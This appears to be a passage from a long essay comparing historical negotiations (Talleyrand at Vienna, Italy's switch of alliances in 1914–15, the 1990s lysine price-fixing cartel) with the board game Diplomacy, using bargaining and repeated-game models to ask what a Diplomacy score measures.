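Talleyrand's campaign in the autumn required a different skill, for which the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic". His book *The art of political manipulation* (1986) illustrates it with twelve stories, including Lincoln's debates with Douglas and a parliamentary trick that defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to mergers of local councils, define it as exploiting attitudes an audience already has so that likely losers can become winners, and distinguish it from rhetoric, the art of persuasion. One method is to bring another dimension into the dispute. Drew and Fahey (2018), in *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners*, argue that this can rescue policymakers who have already lost badly on an issue and whose rhetoric has failed.

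A small example shows why this can work. Suppose three states divide 100 districts by majority vote, and each wants as many as possible.

| Plan | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose states A, B and C must choose among plans X, Y and Z. B and C prefer Y to X, A and C prefer Z to Y, and A and B prefer X to Z, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the states vote on X against Y and then put the winner up against Z, Y wins the first vote and Z the second. If they begin with Y against Z and put the winner up against X, Z wins the first vote and X the second. The preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

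Voters can counter this by looking ahead. In the first sequence, B should vote for X even though it prefers Y, because Y would then lose to Z and leave B with nothing. With votes from A and B, X wins the first round and then beats Z. The order of the votes still matters, but whoever sets it has to anticipate this kind of voting. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, names instability, strategic voting and agenda manipulation as the forces that Riker saw everywhere in political change.

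The congress did not decide by majority vote, so the example applies only loosely. But Talleyrand did replace the Four's question of who had won the war, which left France alone, with the question of who had a legal right to take part, which gave many small states the same interest as France. In December, Castlereagh and Metternich made a similar move against Prussia by turning the argument over Saxony into one over who should attend the conference.

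Diplomacy players face the same kind of instability, and they also reframe disputes, for instance by persuading two enemies that a third player is the real danger. But they can't put a decision to a vote of their choosing.

### Moves with no counterpart on the board

The seats in Diplomacy are fixed, so players never face Talleyrand's first problem, which was gaining admission to the negotiations. A player in trouble also cannot bring in a newcomer or challenge a rival's right to play, whereas the rule Talleyrand proposed would have put Murat's right to take part in doubt.

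The way of reaching decisions changed too. The Committee of Five, which nobody had planned in that form, came to settle territorial questions and met 41 times. The Committee of Eight, which kept general questions such as the slave trade and the ranking of diplomats, met only nine times in the same period before the final conferences. In the board game, the rules are fixed, so players cannot make such a change.

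Besides creating the new Polish kingdom, the delegates set up a German Confederation and confirmed an enlarged Kingdom of the Netherlands. The founders of a new state have to anticipate the interests it will have. One proposal would have given Saxony to Prussia and compensated the Saxon king with a new country on the left bank of the Rhine. Castlereagh refused because he expected such a small state to fall under French influence. Diplomacy players can agree to keep their units out of a province, but they cannot set up an independent government there.

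Finally, in November 1815, after Napoleon's second defeat, the Four renewed their alliance and agreed to meet "at fixed periods" to consult on their common interests and the peace of Europe. They set no end date for the meetings, and France joined in 1818. Webster thinks this system contributed a good deal to Europe's security, but adds that the continental governments used the meetings against liberal and constitutional movements and that the system soon broke down. Diplomacy's rules schedule talks before every turn, and the talks stop when the game ends, so its results can't show whether a negotiator could set up meetings that others would keep attending.

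### Rules that stay fixed in the short run

One could object that Vienna is an extreme case, since most negotiators work under rules they cannot change before the deal is due. A party in a parliament has to accept the number of seats it won, and a company bidding for a contract has to accept the terms of the tender. Riker's own theory partly supports this objection. *Leadership, manipulation and democracy* explains that he thought disputes with two or more dimensions seldom have a stable outcome unless institutions or something else limit the choices. So where bargaining produces lasting results, we should expect to find some rules that stay fixed.

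Vienna partly supports this. Once the Committee of Five existed, it took about a month to agree on the main territorial terms, with little further argument over procedure. A good Diplomacy player's skills would have been very useful during that month. But rules that are fixed during one negotiation may be the result of an earlier one. The delegates had taken more than three months to reach that point, and admitting France had already made it impossible for Prussia to get all of Saxony.

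A Diplomacy score is better evidence of how well someone bargains inside an established committee than of how well they can get onto one or decide what it may discuss. As a measure of general political ability, it probably overstates the ability of a player who is good at tactics and alliances but has never had to deal with procedure. It could also understate the ability of someone like Talleyrand, who in the autumn of 1814 had a weak position and no allies among the Four, and did much of his work by disputing the rules.

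## Italy's choice in 1914 and 1915, and how often allies keep their word

When the First World War began, Italy was in a strong bargaining position. It was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but their enemies also wanted its help, and it could stay out of the fighting while both sides made offers. After nearly nine months, it signed a secret treaty with its allies' enemies.

Italy is also one of the seven powers in Diplomacy, so the game can be compared directly with history. The player begins in 1901 with units in Rome, Naples and Venice, next to the Austrian supply centre of Trieste, a city the real Italy also wanted. The player starts without any treaties, whereas the real Italy had been allied with Austria-Hungary since 1882.

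### The Triple Alliance

The three governments renewed their alliance several times, most recently in December 1912. Its main obligations were defensive. Under the terms in GHDI's *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*, Germany and Austria-Hungary had to help Italy if France attacked it without direct provocation, and Italy had to help Germany in the same situation. All three had to fight if two or more outside great powers attacked a member without provocation. If a member felt forced to make war on a great power that threatened it, the others owed it only benevolent neutrality. No member could join an alliance against another.

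Under Article VII of the 1912 treaty, if Austria or Italy had to occupy territory in the Balkans, even temporarily, the two governments first had to agree on compensation for the other country.

In July 1914 Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum without consulting Italy. Manfried Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*, thinks Italy was formally right to call this a breach. Italy then asked for compensation, and Germany urged Austria to offer the Trentino, the mainly Italian-speaking district around Trento. Emperor Franz Joseph replied that he would rather abdicate.

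Italy declared its neutrality on 2 August, arguing that the alliance was defensive and that Austria had declared war first. Stefano Marcuzzi's *London, Treaty of (1915)* (2019), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, mentions other reasons: the unfinished occupation of Libya, a parliament with a strong majority against war, and dependence on raw materials from Britain, whose navy could easily attack Italy.

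The legal argument was nevertheless a reasonable reading of the treaty. Diplomacy players can also make conditional promises, such as a promise to help Austria if Russia attacks it. But everyone can see whether Russia attacked once the players reveal their orders. It is much harder to settle whether somebody provoked an attack, and in 1914 each government had its own answer.

### Bargaining with both sides

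Britain, France and Russia, known as the Entente, all approached Italy in the first eight days of August. According to Marcuzzi, their offers included Trento, Trieste and the Albanian port of Valona. On 8 August Austrian ministers discussed what to do about Italy. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, told them he had nothing left to mobilise against an Italian attack and that "no price was too high" for Italian neutrality. Count Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, suggested tricking Italy. Germany would promise it the land, supposedly behind Austria's back, and a second contract between Germany and Austria would cancel the promise. Rauchensteiner reports that two Hungarian politicians objected that Italy would not be so easy to fool.

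For months Austria offered nothing Italy wanted. When Italy raised Article VII again in February 1915, the new Austrian foreign minister, Count Burián, surprised the Italian ambassador with a counterclaim for compensation over Italy's occupation of Valona and the Dodecanese islands. On 16 February the Italian foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, sent Italy's ambassador in London a list of demands to put to the Entente.

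On 8 March, Franz Joseph agreed to give up the Trentino, but he still refused to give up Trieste. Shortly before, Germany had offered to partly compensate Austria by returning part of Silesia, which Prussia had taken in the eighteenth century, and by lending Austria gold. A Diplomacy player can leave a province open for an ally's unit to occupy, but has no money to lend.

The talks then stalled over when Italy would get the land. Austria wanted to hand it over after the war, and Italy wanted it at once. Sonnino argued that by the end of the war Italy would have done everything it had promised, while Austria would only have promised to cede territory if its parliament agreed. Men from the ceded districts would meanwhile still be fighting and dying in the Austrian army. Germany offered to guarantee the transfer, but Sonnino still insisted that it happen immediately.

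Sonnino had good reason to worry. On 29 April Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, urged Austria to give way, arguing that the victor would decide what Europe looked like and could make up for any sacrifice. Rauchensteiner takes this to mean that Austria might recover the land at the first good opportunity. Austrian ministers had ruled out a war of revenge in March, but Italy could not hold them or their successors to that.

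Italy was not negotiating honestly either. On 16 March its prime minister, Antonio Salandra, wrote to Sonnino that Austria should "be allowed to believe that we regard a friendly solution as possible". He added that this became more important the less the Italians themselves believed in such a solution. Many Diplomacy players have misled a neighbour in the same way while arranging an attack with someone else.

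The Entente was quicker to agree, because Britain and France badly needed help. The main obstacle was Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Russia wanted part of it for Serbia, and Sonnino eventually gave up his claim to Spalato, now Split. The four governments signed the Treaty of London on 26 April, and Italy agreed to enter the war within a month. Under the treaty, which Britain published as *Agreement between France, Russia, Great Britain and Italy* (1920), Italy would get the Trentino and the land north of it up to the Brenner Pass, Trieste, Istria and much of Dalmatia. It would also have Valona, the Dodecanese, a share of any war indemnity and a British loan of at least £50 million.

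Italy renounced the Triple Alliance only about a week after signing the Treaty of London, so for a few days it had treaties with both sides. Burián replied that the alliance ran until 1920 and that Italy could not end it earlier. The alliance allowed Italy to stay neutral in August 1914, but by signing the Treaty of London, Italy broke its promise not to join an alliance against a fellow member. When Italy declared war on Austria on 23 May, Franz Joseph accused it of "perfidy whose like history does not know", as quoted in *Emperor Franz Josef on the Italian Declaration of War, 23 May 1915*.

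### What the alternatives were worth

Italy could ask for so much because it had alternatives. Suppose an agreement between Italy and the Entente is worth 100 in total, and the two must decide how to divide it. If the talks fail, Italy gets *d* and the Entente gets *e*. In the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, Italy's share *x* is the one that maximises

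(x − d)(100 − x − e)

which gives

x = d + (100 − d − e)/2

Each side first gets what it would have had without an agreement, and they split the rest equally. If neither would get anything without an agreement, Italy gets 50 out of 100. If neutrality is worth 30 to Italy and the other side would still get nothing, Italy gets 30 + 70/2 = 65.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) that some alternatives work differently. An actor may benefit from an alternative while the talks continue, or only after walking out of them. In the second case, a threat to leave is credible only if leaving pays more than staying. If Italy expects 50 from an agreement, nobody will believe that it would leave for 30. An option of this kind, worth *w*, gives Italy

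x = max(50, w)

if the two sides are equally patient. When Binmore and his colleagues had people bargain over a sum that shrank with each delay, this rule predicted the results better than an equal split of whatever the outside option left over.

| Value of Italy's alternative | Italy's share if the alternative pays during the talks | Italy's share if it pays only after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
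| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Italy had both kinds of alternative. It enjoyed the benefits of neutrality while it bargained, so neutrality raised its share even when staying neutral was worth less than an agreement. Italy could accept an offer from the Entente only by giving up on a deal with Austria, so that offer set a minimum that Austria had to match. If a deal with Austria was worth 100 in total and the Entente's offer was worth 110 to Italy, no division of the 100 would have been enough. Rauchensteiner thinks this is roughly what happened, since the Entente had conceded more than Austria could offer even in the best case.

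The Entente could make Italy a generous offer because most of the land it promised belonged to Austria. In Diplomacy, France can likewise promise Italy an Austrian supply centre without giving up one of its own.

Other countries can also change what an alternative is worth. Britain's blockade hurt Italy's economy, and British agents in Italian ports looked for cargo bound for Germany that the navy could seize. If this cut the value of neutrality from 30 to 10, Italy's share of an agreement with the Entente would fall from 65 to 55. But the Entente's position also worsened in early 1915, as its campaign against Turkey began to fail. If *e* fell from 0 to −20, Italy's share would rise to 65 again. Nobody can put real numbers on these quantities for 1915, but the formula shows why Italy could demand more even as neutrality became less attractive.

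### Why waiting earns so little in Diplomacy

Neutrality benefits Italy much less on the board. Italy begins the game with three of the 22 units, or 14%. If it stays at home while the other powers take the 12 unowned supply centres, it will still have three units, but out of a total of 34, or 9%.

War also does less lasting damage in Diplomacy. A power that loses a unit but keeps its centres can build another, so France and Germany might fight for five game years and end up exactly as strong as before. Real wars kill soldiers and use up money and weapons, and a country that stays out may become stronger relative to those that fight. Italy's war left around a million people dead or crippled. Counting supply centres would include Trieste as a gain but omit these losses.

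An uncommitted player can still profit. If Austria and France both want Italy's support, Italy can play one off against the other, much as Sonnino did. Under the traditional rules, it can also get an equal share of a draw if another player protects it from those who would gain by eliminating it. Under the scoring in Cicero's league, however, a player with three centres once all 34 were owned could get at most about 5%, well below an equal share.

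Good players therefore learn to choose a partner early. A high score shows that they can tell which partner to choose and when to change, but it probably overstates their ability to judge whether to choose one at all. It may also understate the ability of a patient negotiator who would be good at winning concessions in return for staying out.

Waiting was risky in the real war too. Italy joined when the Entente needed it most, but Germany and Austria broke through the Russian lines at Gorlice between the signing of the treaty and Italy's declaration of war. Salandra had expected a war lasting a few months or a year at most.

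### Salandra, Giolitti and the negotiation at home

Most deputies in the Italian parliament followed Giovanni Giolitti, who had been prime minister until March 1914. Giolitti thought Italy was too weak for a war on this scale and could get "quite a lot" from Germany and Austria by staying neutral. *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Italy)* (2016), another article in 1914-1918-online, explains how Salandra and Sonnino could nevertheless sign the Treaty of London without parliament. The constitution gave the king authority over foreign affairs, and Italian liberals generally regarded them as a matter for the king, the prime minister and the foreign minister.

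Salandra wanted the war for domestic reasons as well as for the land Italy might gain. Andrea Baravelli writes in *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Italy)* that Salandra saw it as a chance to break Giolitti's hold on politics and unite the middle classes behind a large conservative party.

In May 1915 the plan nearly failed. Giolitti returned to Rome, and deputies who opposed the war left visiting cards at his house as a kind of vote, according to Turismo FVG's *Interventionists and neutralists the glorious month of May*. Newspapers printed Austria's latest offer, which looked very generous to readers who knew nothing of the Treaty of London. Salandra resigned on 13 May. Crowds demanded war and threatened Giolitti and his supporters. On 16 May the king refused Salandra's resignation. Giolitti did not want to oppose the king, so he left Rome. On 20 May the chamber gave the government full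 powers by 407 votes to 74.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader negotiates both with foreign governments and with the people at home who must approve an agreement, such as a parliament or a party. Putnam called this a two-level game. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would gain enough support at home. Two governments can conclude a deal only if it is in both win-sets.

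Suppose Italy and Austria are again dividing 100. Austria's leaders can win approval at home for any deal that gives Italy 60 or less, and Italy's leaders can win approval for any deal that gives Italy 40 or more, so Italy's share can be anywhere from 40 to 60. If the Italian parliament insists on at least 55, the range narrows to 55 to 60, which favors Italy. If it insists on 65, no deal is possible. Opposition at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator, but too much of it makes agreement impossible.

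In March 1915 both sides cited pressure at home when they argued over how soon Austria should hand over land to Italy. Germany's envoy in Rome, the former chancellor Bernhard von Bülow, told Sonnino that an immediate transfer would cause a revolution in Vienna and that parliament there would have to consent. Sonnino replied that no Italian government could restrain the public for the whole war if Italy had to wait until peace for the land. He also pointed out that Austria's promise was worth less to Italy if the Austrian parliament could refuse its consent after the war. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when leaders break an agreement because they cannot get it approved at home.

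Salandra committed Italy to war before asking parliament to support it. In Putnam's model, leaders usually negotiate within limits that their supporters set. In Italy the government, the king and the crowds moved those limits, although most Italians probably still opposed the war.

Marcuzzi describes how Bülow bought or financed newspapers and bribed deputies to keep Italy neutral, while the British and French ambassadors funded newspapers that favored joining the war, including Benito Mussolini's. A state can negotiate with a government while also trying to influence its public.

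In Diplomacy, a player who promises support needs nobody's permission to give it. This makes promises easier to keep and broken ones more revealing, because the player can't blame a parliament. Players also can't gain an advantage by claiming that a parliament would reject a bad offer. Mattlin's students played in pairs, so each had to agree with a partner, but two people sitting together can settle their differences much faster than Salandra and Giolitti could. A score from the usual game doesn't measure how well a player can get their own side to agree, and probably overstates how well they would do where that is the hardest part.

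### What Italy received in 1919

Sonnino had refused to wait until the end of the war for territory from Austria, but he agreed to wait for the territory the Entente promised. He had little choice, because the Entente had to win the land first. By the peace conference in 1919, Italy had done most of what it had promised, so it had less to bargain with.

Italy had undertaken to fight all the Entente's enemies, but it did not declare war on Turkey until August 1915 or on Germany until August 1916. The Entente was also disappointed by Italy's military effort. The United States had meanwhile joined the war, and President Woodrow Wilson, who had never signed the Treaty of London, rejected it as imperialist. Britain and France were glad to give Italy less. It received the Trentino, the land up to the Brenner Pass, Trieste and Istria, but hardly any of Dalmatia and almost no colonial territory.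 Italian nationalists called this a "mutilated victory".

In Diplomacy, a player who, as Italy, helps France take Munich in return for later help runs the same risk, because France may no longer need Italy once it has Munich. But the game has only seven players, so no outside power can join after the fighting and refuse to recognise what France promised.

### How often allies keep their word

Franz Joseph thought Italy's behaviour had no precedent. Political scientists have tested how unusual it was by counting how often allies do what they promised when war comes. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies had fought alongside their partners only about 27% of the time. If alliances were so unreliable, it was hard to see why governments bothered with them.

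In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell thought the measure was flawed because many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They checked whether each war from 1816 to 1944 had triggered a specific treaty obligation and, if so, whether the ally had met it. Allies met these obligations 74.5% of the time. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* uses the same approach for its figure of about 75%.

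Whether Italy counts as having kept its word in 1914 depends on how the case is coded. Italy failed if the standard is fighting beside Austria. But its neutrality probably met the terms of the treaty, and by that standard Italy broke its word in 1915.

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found a much lower rate in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), which extended the period to 2003. States had honoured 50% of their commitments overall, with a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% from then on. Adding the later wars therefore accounts for about 16 of the 24.5 percentage points between the two studies. The other 8.5 must come mainly from differences in data and coding for the earlier wars.

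How often allies appear to keep their word can depend heavily on whether researchers count each member's promise separately, especially after 1945, when many alliances were large. Suppose 20 states promise to defend each other, someone attacks one of them, and four of the other 19 come to its aid. If each member counts separately, the alliance contributes four promises kept and 15 broken. If the researchers ask only whether the victim got help, the case counts as a success.

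*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) uses updated data and different coding rules to estimate that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in war over the past two centuries. A reasonable estimate is between half and three-quarters, depending on the period and the coding rules. Allies break their commitments in war more often than the 75% figure suggests, but Italy was not typical, since few allies go as far as attacking their partner.

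All these figures share a problem, because the alliances tested in war aren't a random sample. Alastair Smith modelled this problem in *Alliance Formation and War* (1995). A government considering an attack will think about whether the target's allies would help. If it expects them to, it may not attack, and the figures then leave out an alliance that worked.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 alliances would hold in a war and 20 would not, and that potential attackers can usually tell which is which. They attack four of the reliable alliances (5%) and ten of the unreliable ones (50%). Researchers would then see allies keep their word in four wars out of 14, or 29%, even though 80% of the alliances were reliable. In the same kind of count, the United States honoured none of its commitments in war after 1945, yet most of its alliances have lasted. Part of the reason may be that other states have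 seldom attacked the countries it was most likely to defend.

Selection may also explain why Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured 74% of offensive pacts but only 41% of defensive ones. Attackers may test defensive pacts that look weak. Governments often sign an offensive pact when they have already decided to fight, as Italy did in London. But selection can also raise these rates, because careful governments avoid promising what they don't expect to deliver.

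Nieman and Gibler, in a post for the website *Political Violence at a Glance*, argue that an ally's strategic circumstances affect its reliability more than democracy or shared values do. That fits Italy, which would have taken a great risk by fighting Britain because it had a long coastline and needed goods from overseas.

These rates are not comparable with the small share of lies that Peskov and colleagues found in Diplomacy. Studies of alliances count only promises that a war has tested, whereas most of the Diplomacy messages were about small matters or were easy to honour. Promise-breaking rates for language models are hard to compare for the same reason. A fairer comparison would count only the promises in Diplomacy that a player had a strong reason to break.

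### Promises without a court

Diplomacy recreates some of the problems Sonnino faced. Whoever carries out their side of a deal first has to trust the other side, and people have much less reason to keep a promise once they have what they wanted. Players can limit the danger by exchanging small favours every turn, so that neither has much to lose at any one time. They can also stay on good terms with several neighbours. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* describes states doing something similar when they spread the risk of an unreliable ally across several partners.

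A similar selection effect occurs in Diplomacy. If Germany believes Italy will support Austria, it may attack someone else, and Italy never has to prove it meant its promise. A player's record of promises kept in battle may therefore understate how useful those promises were.

Governments can make their promises more dependable in ways that Diplomacy players mostly cannot. In the Treaty of London, Italy, Britain, France and Russia agreed to draw up a military convention fixing the minimum force Russia had to use against Austria, and a naval convention for the French and British fleets. If Russia had then sent too few troops, its allies could have pointed to a definite figure. Publishing a treaty or having a parliament approve it can also make it more embarrassing to break, although Italy's treaty was secret and parliament had not approved it.

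A third state can guarantee an agreement, as Germany offered to do for Austria. The guarantor must have a reason to enforce the agreement after one side has done its part, though it need not be neutral. Germany was Austria's main ally, and Falkenhayn was already thinking about what the victors could take back, so Sonnino was probably right to think Germany's guarantee was not enough. In Diplomacy, France could promise to attack whichever of two players broke an agreement. It might keep that promise if the attack also won it a supply centre, but otherwise it would be using its own moves to protect a rival.

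Players have one substitute for enforcement, which is to arrange their units so that betrayal is difficult. Italy and Austria can agree to keep their armies out of Tyrolia and away from Venice and Trieste, so that either would need an extra turn to attack and the other would have warning. A strong player learns to ask for such safeguards and to notice when they are no longer enough. That skill would be useful to states that share a border, but less useful to a negotiator who had to secure a loan, choose a guarantor or write a treaty that would survive a change of government.

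## The lysine cartel, a secret coalition of firms with no fixed end

Five companies fixed the world price of lysine in the early 1990s. Their agreement was a crime, so none of them could complain in public if another broke it, the way a government can when another state breaks a treaty.

Lysine is an amino acid that makes pigs and chickens grow faster. Manufacturers sell it to companies that mix animal feed. One company's lysine is as good as another's, so buyers choose almost entirely on price. Competitors who secretly agree to keep prices up form a cartel. Most of what cartels do stays hidden, but we know a lot about the lysine cartel because an executive who took part recorded it for the FBI.

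### A price war and a truce

Until 1991 three companies made all the world's lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko in Japan, and Sewon in South Korea. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), they were fixing prices by July 1990. Then the Korean company Cheil and the American grain processor Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) entered the market. ADM's plant in Illinois could make 47,000 tonnes a year when it opened, about as much as the United States used. In *Archer Daniels Midland* (1998), the agricultural economist John Connor calculates that by 1993 the expanded plant could make 30% more than the world's other ten lysine plants combined.

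The price of lysine fell from about $1.65 a pound in 1989 to about 70 cents by the middle of 1992. Connor considers 66 cents a reasonable figure for ADM's production cost, and the Asian companies' costs were probably higher. The Commission thinks ADM used the low price partly as a warning. ADM had already told its rivals that it would rather get its share of the market by agreement than by a price war, and it let them inspect the plant so that they would take it seriously.

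*United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit on the appeals of two ADM executives, gives the fullest account of what followed. In June 1992 managers from ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City, partly to stay out of reach of American antitrust law. They easily agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by October and $1.20 by December, but they could not agree on how much each company would sell. ADM wanted a third of the world market, and Ajinomoto, long the largest producer, thought this was far too much.

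The price rose to $1.05, but by the spring of 1993 it was falling again. While the others charged the agreed price, any one company could win customers by charging slightly less. The others then had to match the lower price or lose sales.

In October 1993 Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto in California and threatened to flood the market unless ADM could sell more than the year before. Andreas settled for less than a third of the market in exchange for a large part of the market's future growth. At a meeting in Tokyo that December, the companies set quotas for 1994 of 84,000 tonnes for Ajinomoto, 67,000 for ADM, 46,000 for Kyowa and 34,000 for Sewon. That left 14,000 for Cheil, which had stayed away from the meeting because it wanted more. Cheil joined in March, when the others offered it 17,000.

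### Monthly reports and year-end purchases

Terrance Wilson, who ran ADM's corn processing division, proposed a way to enforce the quotas. Each company would report its monthly sales by phone to Kanji Mimoto, a manager at Ajinomoto. At the end of the year, any company that had sold more than its quota would buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

Suppose ADM cut its price and sold 70,000 tonnes, 3,000 over its quota, and that Kyowa lost those sales and sold only 43,000. ADM would then have to buy 3,000 tonnes from Kyowa. ADM would have earned less on every tonne it sold at the lower price, and Kyowa would still have sold its full 46,000. Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly".

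The arrangement seems to have worked for a while. In his 2001 speech *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged*, Scott Hammond, a senior antitrust prosecutor, describes how the companies met in Hawaii in March 1994 and set the American price at $1.16 a pound, starting the next day. When they compared figures in January 1995, each had sold close to its quota for the year. The sources do not record any year-end purchases, so the threat of having to make them may have been enough to keep the companies near their quotas.

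But the companies had no independent way to check the figures. Past sales helped decide the quotas, and Sewon suspected that Ajinomoto and Kyowa had exaggerated their 1992 sales. It wanted a single accounting firm to examine everyone's books, while the Japanese companies wanted to use their own accountants. According to the European Commission, Sewon would accept 34,000 tonnes if an audit confirmed the others' figures, but otherwise claimed 37,000. They were still arguing about this in May 1994.

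Customers could also mislead the companies. A feed producer might tell ADM that Ajinomoto had offered a lower price, whether or not it had. Andreas and Yamada discussed a system for quickly checking such claims with each other, much as two Diplomacy players might compare what a third has told them.

In August 1994 Sewon demanded 50,000 tonnes for the following year. ADM threatened to sell five times as much in Korea, Sewon's home market, and to drive the world price down to $1.30 a kilogram. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon out. Ajinomoto offered to buy 6,000 tonnes from Sewon and sell them under its own brand. Sewon turned this down too, but agreed to keep charging the cartel's price and reporting its sales. The cartel continued with five companies, only four of which had quotas, but by April 1995 the others were protesting about Sewon's growing sales and had lowered the agreed price in Europe.

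### The informant

Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's bioproducts division, had attended the meetings from the start. He was also stealing millions of dollars from ADM with false invoices. To hide the theft, he told his bosses that an Ajinomoto engineer had offered to name a saboteur in ADM's plant for $10 million. ADM's chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. When an agent asked to tap Whitacre's home telephone to catch the supposed blackmailer, Whitacre admitted he had made the story up and agreed to become an informant to save himself.

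Over the next two and a half years, Whitacre made between 120 and 130 tapes, and the FBI secretly filmed some of the meetings. In Atlanta in January 1995, the executives joked that one of the empty chairs was for the FBI. According to Hammond, an FBI agent dressed as a hotel employee knocked at the door a little later to return a briefcase with a hidden recorder, which Whitacre had left in the restaurant.

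The cartel ended when the FBI raided ADM's offices in June 1995. ADM agreed to pay $100 million for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid, then the largest criminal antitrust fine ever (U.S. Department of Justice, *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million*, 1996). About $70 million of this was for lysine. Andreas and Wilson eventually received prison sentences of 36 and 33 months (U.S. Department of Justice, *ADM Executives Resentenced to Serve Additional Jail Time*, 2000). The European Commission fined the companies about €110 million in total, and the Court of First Instance (2003) reduced the total by about €7 million.

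Connor (1997) estimated in *The Global Lysine Price-Fixing Conspiracy of 1992–1995* that the cartel had overcharged lysine buyers by at least $70 million. Purdue News later reported that he put the figure between $65 million and $140 million. Such estimates depend on what the price would have been without the cartel, which nobody could observe.

The five-company cartel lasted three years, and it's impossible to say how much longer it would have survived without the FBI's intervention. Its members had already been through one collapse in prices and were heading for another quarrel over quotas. A single case also can't show how long cartels usually last. Hammond says similar score sheets and compensation schemes turned up repeatedly in other international cartels, including those for vitamins and citric acid. But prosecutors only know about the cartels they discover, and written accounts make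 a cartel easier to prove in court. Other cartels may have lasted much longer with less paperwork, or fallen apart before anyone noticed them.

### What the companies had that Diplomacy players lack

A Diplomacy player would find much of this familiar. The companies bargained in private, threatened each other and formed smaller groups within the larger one. Before a meeting in June 1993, for example, the four Asian companies agreed to start by offering ADM 54,000 tonnes in the hope of settling at 60,000. ADM insisted on 65,000 and got 67,000 for 1994. A cartel member can't sue a partner that breaks the deal, so it has to rely on threats and on the others' interest in keeping it.

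The law made it harder for the firms to cooperate with each other. Whitacre expected lenient treatment in return for informing on the others, and a year after the raids Ajinomoto offered to help the European Commission prove its case. Diplomacy has no outside authority that rewards a player for exposing an alliance.

Diplomacy players can check each other's public orders, but Ajinomoto could not see Sewon's sales. The companies had to agree on what to report, whom to report it to and who would check it, and they never agreed on the last. A good score in Diplomacy shows that a player can draw conclusions from full information about what others did, but it is little evidence of whether the player could get others to reveal it.

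Money also helped. If ADM sold too much, it could compensate Kyowa by buying lysine from it, without making Kyowa more dangerous to ADM. A Diplomacy player who has taken more than an agreed share can give an ally a supply centre, but the centre supports a unit that the ally might later use against that player.

Perhaps the most important difference from Diplomacy is that the cartel's profits came from outsiders. Feed producers bought lysine month after month, so all five companies could keep profiting at the same time. Allies in Diplomacy eventually run out of other players to take from, and can then only share a draw or turn on each other.

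Each company had to control its own staff, a handicap that Diplomacy players don't have. Andreas worried that the Asian companies' sales agents could make their own deals with customers, and he urged Ajinomoto to set prices centrally, as ADM did. His ADM colleague Whitacre, who was sitting next to him, was helping the FBI record the conversation.

### How much the future has to matter

The companies expected to go on selling lysine for years, which gave each a reason not to cheat. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again.

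Suppose two companies have agreed on a high price. If both keep to it, each earns 10 in every period. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 15 in that period and the other earns nothing. They then fight a price war and earn 4 each in every later period. The weight a company gives to the next period's profits, compared with this period's, is δ. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 now. δ is lower if the company is impatient or thinks the business might end soon.

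A company that always keeps to the agreement can expect

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and one that cheats now can expect

15 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 15 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 4δ = 15 − 11δ

and therefore δ ≥ 5/11, or about 0.45. In other words, cheating brings in an extra 5 once and costs 6 in every period afterwards, so it pays only for a company that cares less than about half as much about the next period as about this one.

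Changing the example shows what the monthly reports and the compensation scheme were for.

| Change to the example | Smallest weight at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Nobody notices the cheating for two periods | 0.67 |
| Compensation reduces the cheater's profit from 15 to 11 | 0.14 |
| The price war is milder and leaves the cheater with 8 instead of 4 | 0.71 |

When detection is slow, a cheater collects the extra 5 twice before being punished, so the companies must care more about the future for the deal to hold. Compensation takes away most of the gain from cheating, so even fairly impatient companies will keep to the deal.

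Punishment is more awkward with five companies than in the example, because a general price war also hurts the companies that kept to the agreement. That is probably why ADM threatened to sell more in Korea. It had discussed the same idea with Ajinomoto in November 1992, "so that Sewon will behave elsewhere".

### When everyone knows the last round

Now suppose the two companies know that their business will close after ten periods. In the tenth period there is no future profit to lose, so both will cheat. Both can foresee this, so they know that keeping to the agreement in the ninth period will bring no reward in the tenth, and they will cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth period and so on back to the first. If both companies are purely selfish and each is certain that the other reasons this way, they never cooperate.

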